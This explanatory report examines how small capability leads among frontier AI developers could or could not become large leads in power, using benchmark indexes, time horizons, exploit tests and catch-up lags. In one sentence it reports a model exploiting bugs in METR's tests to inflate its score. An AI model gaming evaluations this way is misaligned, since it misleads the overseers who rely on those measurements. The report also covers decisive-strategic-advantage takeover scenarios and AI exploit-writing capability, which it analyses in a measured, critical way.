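# How small capability gaps between AI developers could become large gaps in power

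## What it means for one AI developer to be ahead

A frontier developer is a company whose best artificial intelligence (AI) models are among the most capable in the world. Few companies qualify. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that follows the industry, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Even fewer are at the very top. Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) reported in late November that the two companies' best public models had the same score on a leading index of AI skill. Some researchers still think that a slim lead in skill could give one developer, or whoever controls it, a great deal of power over everybody else. Judging that idea requires knowing what these companies make and what it takes for one of them to be ahead.

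To make a model, a developer starts with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and feeds it text, code and images. The network predicts the next fragment of text (a *token*, often a word or part of one). The training software compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it. After a vast number of repetitions, and further rounds of training that reward useful answers and finished tasks, the developer has a model, a file of numbers that can write, program and reason. The developer can load this file onto many chips and run many copies at once, each on a different job.

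Training a model and running it both take computing power, or *compute*. Developers never have enough, so they have to divide it between training the next model and running copies of the current one. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, up from about 103,000 two years earlier. Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been using the most. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers.

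AI developers can differ in how many copies of a model they can run, as well as in how skilled each copy is. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated the output of OpenAI's chips at roughly 19 trillion tokens a day and divided it by the number of tokens a human worker gets through in a day. The result depends heavily on how that second number is estimated. Human thinking speed suggests about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which gives 80 million "digital workers". Using the tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The blended estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covers only tasks that the model can do at all. The estimate is too uncertain to rely on, but the number of copies matters at any value in that range.

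### Score, date and results

The plainest meaning of "ahead" is a higher score. Testers give models *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark covers a narrow skill and loses its use once every good model scores near 100%, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets one capability number, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and the expected score is

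score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score climbs from there. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results: 1,324 of them in the paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if those two never took the same test.

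A single number is a mostly fair summary of a model's skill. Epoch AI found that different benchmarks tend to rank models alike, with a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But two developers can tie on the index and still be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark, while several of them fell short on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

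The units are arbitrary as well. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines every other model's score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that nobody has a scale on which each extra point always represents the same improvement, so a small increase in benchmark score may accompany a large gain in ability or hardly any.

A *time horizon* is meant to be an intuitive measure of AI capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means the system succeeds about half the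 time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it works alone for two hours.

When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a three-point gap would mean tasks about one and a half times as long. This conversion is of limited use because the error bars on time horizons are wide, about a factor of two in each direction according to METR (2026). They are a bit smaller when comparing two models, but METR still saw little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026.

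"Ahead" can also mean reaching a given level of capability earlier. The *time lag*, measured in months, is how long a follower takes to reach the leader's current level. It can be observed only after the follower catches up, but it can be estimated beforehand by dividing the gap in score by the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues made this estimate in late 2025. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, which implies that their developers were a few months apart.

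"Ahead" can also mean that a developer gets more done. Customers, military leaders and rivals care most about this, and it is the hardest kind of lead to read from a chart.

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical AI developers. In January, Birch releases a model that scores 157 on the ECI. Alder's best model scores 150 until June, when Alder releases one that scores 160. Birch's next model, due in September, should match that score. Alder has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of its model, and Birch has enough to run 400,000. Both companies use their models for the same kind of routine work, with each copy attempting one job per day. Alder's model succeeds 92% of the time and Birch's succeeds 90% of the time.

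A *lead*, the distance between a developer and its nearest rival, means little without a stated unit, and a lead in results also needs a stated task. In June, Alder is ahead by three points on score. Birch reached 157 five months before Alder passed that level, but Birch is now the follower, with an expected time lag of three months. Birch is ahead in results on routine work, finishing 360,000 jobs a day to Alder's 92,000. On a problem that only Alder's model can solve, Alder is ahead in results.

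### Capability, effective capability and power

In this report, *capability* is how well a model performs on tests of skill. *Effective capability* is what a developer can get done in the world with its models, which depends on their skill, number and speed, and on the tasks. *Power* is the ability to get results that others would resist or cannot match.

A developer with a capable model can still have little effective capability if it has too few chips or if the model is bad at the task at hand. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because the models see poorly. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong programmer by 2025 standards, had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, so a developer could have topped every coding benchmark with a model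 that was of little use for physical tasks like this one.

Much of the AI industry has effective capability without power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic too. Anthropic's models therefore do an enormous amount of work on hardware owned by other companies, some of which build rival models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that a lot of the world's AI compute is used outside the top developers. A company in this position can do a great deal that its suppliers and customers want done, but it is less able to do things they would resist. It also can't easily dictate terms while a close rival sells nearly the same service. Parekh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price for their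 top models.

### Bostrom, Kokotajlo and the speed of progress

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would follow if one project built a machine far more intelligent than any human before its rivals did. He argued that the project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". He thought this was more likely if the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it, was fast. If the takeoff lasted only days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would complete it before the next project had properly begun, whereas a takeoff lasting decades would give rivals time to copy the leader and overtake it. But *Superintelligence* allows that the leading project may gain the advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

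In the online reading group discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

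In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that gradual progress could also turn a small lead into a large gap in power. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that, since industrialisation began, a power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the rest. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, and technological leads of that length are fairly common. If a company kept its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's, its lead might last the few years that mattered.

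In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where "DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the developers to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which help both developers, the time gap shrinks.

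For example, suppose the leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100 and is finding 100 a year, so the follower is a year behind. Public research then booms and gives each of them 900 new ideas over the next year, while the leader finds another 100 itself and the follower finds 50. The leader now has 1,200 ideas and the follower has 1,050. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 150, but because the follower is now gaining 950 ideas a year, it is only about two months behind.

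General acceleration therefore shortens a lead in time, unless the leader produces much of the acceleration itself. Kokotajlo maintained that exception, and thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined the company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism that its technology had made far more effective, rather than fighting a war against it. He remains worried, and in July 2026 he and five co-authors called for slower research and for spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

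### The argument in five premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the strong version of this view the "dominance doctrine". On that doctrine, AI that automates AI research turns even a small lead into one that nobody can close, and the leader then converts it into military supremacy. Its opponents hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine": AI takes over a good deal of human work and leaves the economic and geopolitical order standing. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates Bostrom's reasoning as a list of premises, and a single one of them covers the whole step from superintelligence to decisive strategic advantage. That is too few for the present purpose, because people who reject the conclusion get off at different stops. For companies that are close together, the argument runs:

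1. The leading developers differ a little in skill.
2. On some tasks, a small difference in skill makes a large difference in results.
3. The leader can use those results to keep or widen its lead.
4. The results convert into power.
5. Existing checks, such as competitors, courts and governments, do not respond in time.

If all these premises are true, a small lead in capability becomes a large lead in power. Power over a single market or government ministry would count, so the conclusion is more modest than world domination. It still depends on every premise. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is only about 33%. However, if the first premise is false because the capability gap is actually large, there is more reason to worry.

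Measurement can show whether the developers differ only a little, despite the problems with units. It can also show whether small differences in skill produce large differences in results, at least for models and tasks that exist today. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had the impression that two models of late 2025 were only incrementally better than earlier ones, yet tipped "across an invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve much harder coding problems. His impression could be tested.

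The claim that a leading AI developer can keep or widen its lead rests partly on measurement and partly on forecasts. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's Sarah Friar (2026) describes a loop in which better models make better products, which bring in more use and more learning, which improve the models again. One can count the users and the revenue, but can only forecast whether the loop will improve the leader's models faster than rivals can copy them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes two possible outcomes: rivals invest and copy until the early advantage erodes, or economic feedback widens the gap until the follower cannot recover, which is the state the title refers to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a further possibility, an intelligence explosion in which AI that replaces human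 researchers compresses decades of progress into years or months. How much of that progress would go to the developer that started slightly ahead is also a matter of forecasting.

The claims that results will turn into power and that the checks will come too late are both forecasts. People look to history for evidence, but they interpret it differently. One member of Grace's reading group cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, where a few hundred men with better technology brought down empires. Others replied that the Spaniards were also helped by disease and many local allies. In 2014, Christiano predicted that established powers would act against a firm that came to dominate the economy. He thought such a firm would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's without serious repercussions, provided that AI did not improve in a rapid and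 unexpected jump.

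## Why a small difference in skill can mean a large difference in results

In the example of Alder and Birch, a two-point difference in success rates hardly mattered because each routine job was independent of the others. The argument about power depends on tasks where a little extra skill matters far more. Some jobs have many steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. Others produce nothing of value until every part works, and one part may be slightly too hard for the weaker model.

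### Long chains of steps

Suppose that a model gets each step of a job right with probability p. Suppose too that its mistakes are independent (a slip at one step makes a slip at the next neither more nor less likely) and final (the model never goes back and repairs one). The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find how long a job the model completes at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

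n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Length completed at 50% success | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On a ten-step job, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time is nearly as good as one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. On a 1,000-step job, the first model succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while the second succeeds more than a third of the time.

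When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Going from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length, because it halves the error rate. Going from 50% to 50.5% adds the same half a point to a test score but lengthens the job by only 1% to 2%. The gain in length from half a point is largest for a developer whose model is already very reliable.

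*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and points out that progress seems to fade on a chart of short-test scores even while the length of job AI can complete grows exponentially. To keep doubling that length, a developer needs accuracies of 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and so on, so each doubling adds half as much to the score as the one before.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how well models carry out long jobs. Other researchers had attributed failures on long tasks to poor reasoning, so Sinha's team designed a task that needs almost none. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model was given all the knowledge and the whole plan, only its execution could go wrong.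 Five of the seven models in the main test got the first turn right every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was completing the task less than half the time.

The formula can't explain this result, since a model with perfect accuracy per step ought to go on forever. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the model had to work with more and more text. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long text better, but they still did worse after earlier errors. Models that reason before they answer were not affected by earlier errors in this way.

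These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models. They are useful for judging a lead because several models with perfect scores on a single step differed a lot in how many steps they could complete. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one turn, while the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

### Longer tasks in practice

METR's time horizon measures a task by the hours a skilled person needs, because real work doesn't come in numbered steps. By that measure, the tasks AI models can handle have quickly become longer. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*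 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, put recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a follower three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's.

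The exact figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. Such an error would shift every model's horizon in the same direction, so it affects comparisons between rivals less.

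Doubling the length of a task makes it much harder for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rival whose horizon is half the leader's may be close behind or far behind, depending on how long the two horizons are.

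The lengths may also not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's.

METR's data also allow a check on pⁿ itself. Under that formula, the length that a model completes half the time is always about 3.1 times the length that it completes 80% of the time, whatever p is. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of about 5.5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that the organisation fits instead:

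length at success rate s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which is a gentle slope. If the leader's horizon is twice the follower's, and a task is four times as long as the follower's horizon, then under pⁿ the leader succeeds 25% of the time and the follower 6%. On METR's curve, with GPT-5's slope, the figures are about 36% and 24%, so the leader's advantage is much smaller.

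The slope is gentle partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed probably each included some part it could not do, because bad luck at one step among hundreds would not produce that pattern.

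### Tasks that pay nothing until every part works

A proof fails if one step is false, and a program that will not start is useless to a customer, however good the rest of the code is. On tasks like these, a model that can do nine of the ten parts gets the same result as one that can do none. A slightly better model that can also do the tenth part gets the whole reward.

The best-documented case involves two successive Anthropic models. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because of the model's skill at breaking into software. The company's previous best model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the two on ordinary benchmarks and on a test of *exploits*, programs that use a software flaw to gain unauthorised control.

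| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Olympiad mathematics proofs (USAMO 2026) | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| Full exploits in the Firefox test | 0.8% | 72.4% |

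For the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model a collection of flaws in an old version of the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already repaired them. In 250 trials each, Opus 4.6 produced two full exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The result for Opus 4.6 was consistent with Anthropic's earlier work on the same browser, in which it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these rates don't show how often either model would succeed against the complete browser.

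The two models are between 3 and 13 points apart on most of the ordinary tests and more than 70 points apart on the exploits. Part of this contrast arises because percentages have little room to rise once a model is above 90%. Odds (successes divided by failures) avoid that problem. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 1.6 times those of Opus 4.6 on the science questions, 3.7 times on the software repairs, and about 325 times in the Firefox test.

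On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, a fixed gap in capability multiplies the odds of success by an amount that depends only on the benchmark's slope. If a single number captured each model's skill, the Firefox test would need a slope about four and a half times as steep as that of SWE-bench Verified, and nearly twelve times as steep as that of the science questions, to produce such different results. Mythos Preview may also be better at exploits than its general skill would suggest. The scores are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from the test's slope and how much from extra skill at exploits.

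The olympiad result alone shows that the difference in skill was not tiny, and Anthropic described the model as a "striking leap". The comparison therefore shows that a moderate gap on most tests can accompany an enormous gap on one kind of task. It is weaker evidence about developers whose models score only a point or two apart.

### How far the Firefox result holds up

Almost every successful trial relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic reran the test without them. Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Opus 4.6's rate was roughly zero.

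The original 181 successes therefore came mostly from Mythos Preview repeatedly exploiting the same two easy flaws, which were available in nearly every trial. This is a threshold effect, but the size of the gap also depended heavily on which flaws people chose to include in the collection. The models were more than 70 points apart with the two flaws included and about four points apart without them. A harder collection might have left both models at zero.

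The choice of flaws even changed which of the weaker models did better. Counting partial successes, Opus 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 15.2% to 4.4% in the original test. Without the two flaws, Sonnet 4.6 led by 12.0% to 7.6%. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet 4.6 had wasted effort on two promising flaws that it could not finish exploiting.

Later tests covered many more targets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two academic benchmarks that appeared after Mythos Preview did. On ExploitBench, which has 41 repaired flaws in a widely used browser component, Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21, and no other model in the same test setup achieved it on any. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws across many kinds of software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15, a ratio of about ten to one, compared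 with ninety to one in the Firefox test. If successes through a flaw other than the intended one are included, the figures are 226 and 36, or about six to one.

Cheng and colleagues all work at Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides an outside check. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

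The model still has a large advantage across a wide range of targets, perhaps six to ten times over the previous model on the broadest test. The ninety-fold figure applies only to one collection of flaws. The advantage was also temporary, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later rival scored 100% on ExploitBench.

### Is the jump only in the scoring?

Some of the apparent suddenness comes from how testers score models. Suppose a developer raises its model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a tenth of a point at a time, and tests each version on a 1,000-step job marked pass or fail. The pass rate is still below 1% when accuracy reaches 99.5%, but it rises to 5% at 99.7%, 14% at 99.8% and 37% at 99.9%. If the developer measured the share of correct steps instead, it would see steady improvement with no jump.

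All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The Firefox test also gave half marks for partial control, and on that measure Opus 4.6 averaged about 8% over all trials and Mythos Preview 78%. Counting only full successes exaggerated the difference a great deal, since the ratio was ninety to one on that count and about ten to one with partial credit, but ten to one is still a wide gap. In the version without the two easy flaws, full successes almost vanished, but the average marks were about 4% and 45%, so partial credit shows a much larger gap there than the full-success rates do.

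ExploitBench gives credit for smaller steps, checking 16 abilities separately and grouping them into five tiers. Even with this finer scoring, some barriers stopped one generation of models but not the next. Cheng and colleagues found that every model could reach the lowest tier, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the next stage, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier after that.

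The dispute matters more for forecasting than for power. Graded tests are better for predicting a jump, because they show a model progressing through the lower stages of a task before its pass rate changes. But measuring what a developer can get done requires scoring the task by its results in the world, and some tasks have no value unless they succeed completely. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher rate would be a bonus. If one developer's model can make such a breakthrough and its rival's cannot, the difference in results is real even though the difference in skill built up gradually.

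### Checking, retrying and better tools

The formula pⁿ assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but people and current models can correct their mistakes. Current models, for example, run their code, read the error message and try again. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the formula only as an illustration.

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error. Those errors still compound, but the model performs like one with 99.9% accuracy and reaches 693 steps instead of 69. A follower that is good at checking its work can therefore match a leader that is more accurate but repairs fewer of its mistakes. However, a leader with 99.5% accuracy that improved its checking enough to repair 19 out of 20 mistakes would reach about 2,770 steps.

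Checkpoints do more to help the follower. If the 1,000-step job is divided into ten blocks of 100 steps, with a reliable test at the end of each, the model can redo any block that fails. A 99% model gets a block right 37% of the time, so it needs 2.7 attempts per block on average and finishes the job after about 2,700 steps. A 99.9% model finishes after about 1,100. The weaker model, which almost never succeeded without checkpoints, now always finishes eventually. It takes about two and a half times as many steps as the stronger model, which a follower with plenty of chips may be happy to accept.

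The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at a whole task. Opus 4.6 had a 0.8% success rate in the Firefox test. If each try were independent, about 160 tries would give it a 72% chance of at least one success, but the tries are not independent. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could use only one of the flaws, and that one unreliably, while Mythos Preview could use four. Trying again doesn't help with a flaw that the model can't exploit at all. Similarly, extra attempts could have raised GPT-5's score on the third of METR's tasks where its results were mixed, but not on the third that it always failed. Repetition also helps only when success is easy to recognise and the situation allows more than one try.

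Better tools can make up for a model's weakness, though there is little evidence that they can do so completely. The software around a model (its *scaffold* or *harness*) determines what the model can see, which programs it can run and how long it may work. One other model on the ExploitBench leaderboard achieved full control using a private scaffold built by its operators, but on only 2 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, show that better conditions can help the stronger model just as much. With corrected tasks and about four times as long to work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, and Mythos Preview rose from 82% to 92.1%.

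Mozilla's experience is more encouraging for the follower. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* attributes Mozilla's success at finding flaws to better models and much better techniques for running them at scale. A follower can work on such techniques without waiting for its next model. Whether these techniques close the gap depends on the task, and weaker models do well at looking for flaws.

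### Where small differences stay small

Finding flaws in software is mostly a search. Many copies of a model can search different parts of the code at once, and each discovery is useful by itself. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at this than earlier models on the same budget. The organisations it followed reported far more serious flaws after the model's release, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The model's advantage was clearer in judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

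The same goes for any large job that divides into independent pieces. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or copies of a model could do them side by side. A slightly weaker model solves slightly fewer of them, and the shortfall does not compound. Customer enquiries, translations and routine reports are mostly like this, as were the jobs of Alder and Birch, so the cost of running each copy can matter more than a small difference in skill. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by only about three points, but it used 4.9 times fewer tokens per task. For a developer with a fixed supply of chips, that saving would matter much more than the three points.

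People and slow processes can also keep a difference in results small. In a pilot experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is useful but much smaller than the gap in the Firefox test, even though Fable 5 is some months newer than Opus 4.6. Any improvement in running time counted, with no threshold to pass, and participants could work around the model's mistakes.

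Finally, a lead in score makes little difference on work that is still too hard for every model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that calls for judgement, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The leading developers will stay level on such work until one of them has a model that can do it.

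## How far apart the developers are and how fast rivals catch up

A lead on a hard task is worth more the longer it lasts. Among the top American developers, a lead usually lasts weeks or a few months, and the best Chinese and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) follow some months later. More exact figures are less reliable, because two reasonable methods can put the same model six weeks or six months behind.

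### Measuring a lag

The time lag that matters for power is how long the follower will take to catch up with the leader. Because that has yet to happen, most published figures instead measure how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. The two lags can differ. In June, Alder has only just passed Birch's score of 157, so the backward-looking lag is zero, but the forward-looking lag is still three months.

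A backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than lags averaged over every day.

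The choice of test matters even more. Just after Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculated that model's backward-looking lag in several ways.

| Index | Lag from the nearest American models | Lag from fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

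For the first column, the article took the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3 and estimated a date between their releases. For the second, it fitted a smooth curve to each country's best scores and measured the distance between the curves. The curves depend less on when a company happened to release a particular model, but they also smooth out real jumps, so they may overstate how far behind a follower is when it has just made a leap.

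The two indexes give different results because they weight skills differently. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

The article also put Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that was so good at exploits, at about 161 on the ECI, and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. That lag is nearly twice the backward-looking figure because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Chinese models may catch up sooner than projected. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already level with Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, on Raschka's index, though Chinese models may look closer on that index than they would on the ECI.

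The measured lag also depends on which date counts as a model's release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the release of its weights, and the day a particular user can run it. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after hosted access began. Raschka uses the date the weights came out and gets a lag at release of 95 days, so using the start of hosted access would make it 84. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run the model, so many people who can download it may never be able to run it.

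### The gap between the leaders

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), no later model has come close, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. That figure is per model, and a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own top model.

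The scores from autumn 2026 are close together. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the October scores, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) added a new record in November.

| Model | Developer | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Anthropic | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 |
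| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 1.6 points a month. At that rate, Google was about two months behind in October, and Anthropic's five-point lead in November equaled about three months of progress. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, as they did when the index launched, Fable 5.2 could handle tasks about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra could.

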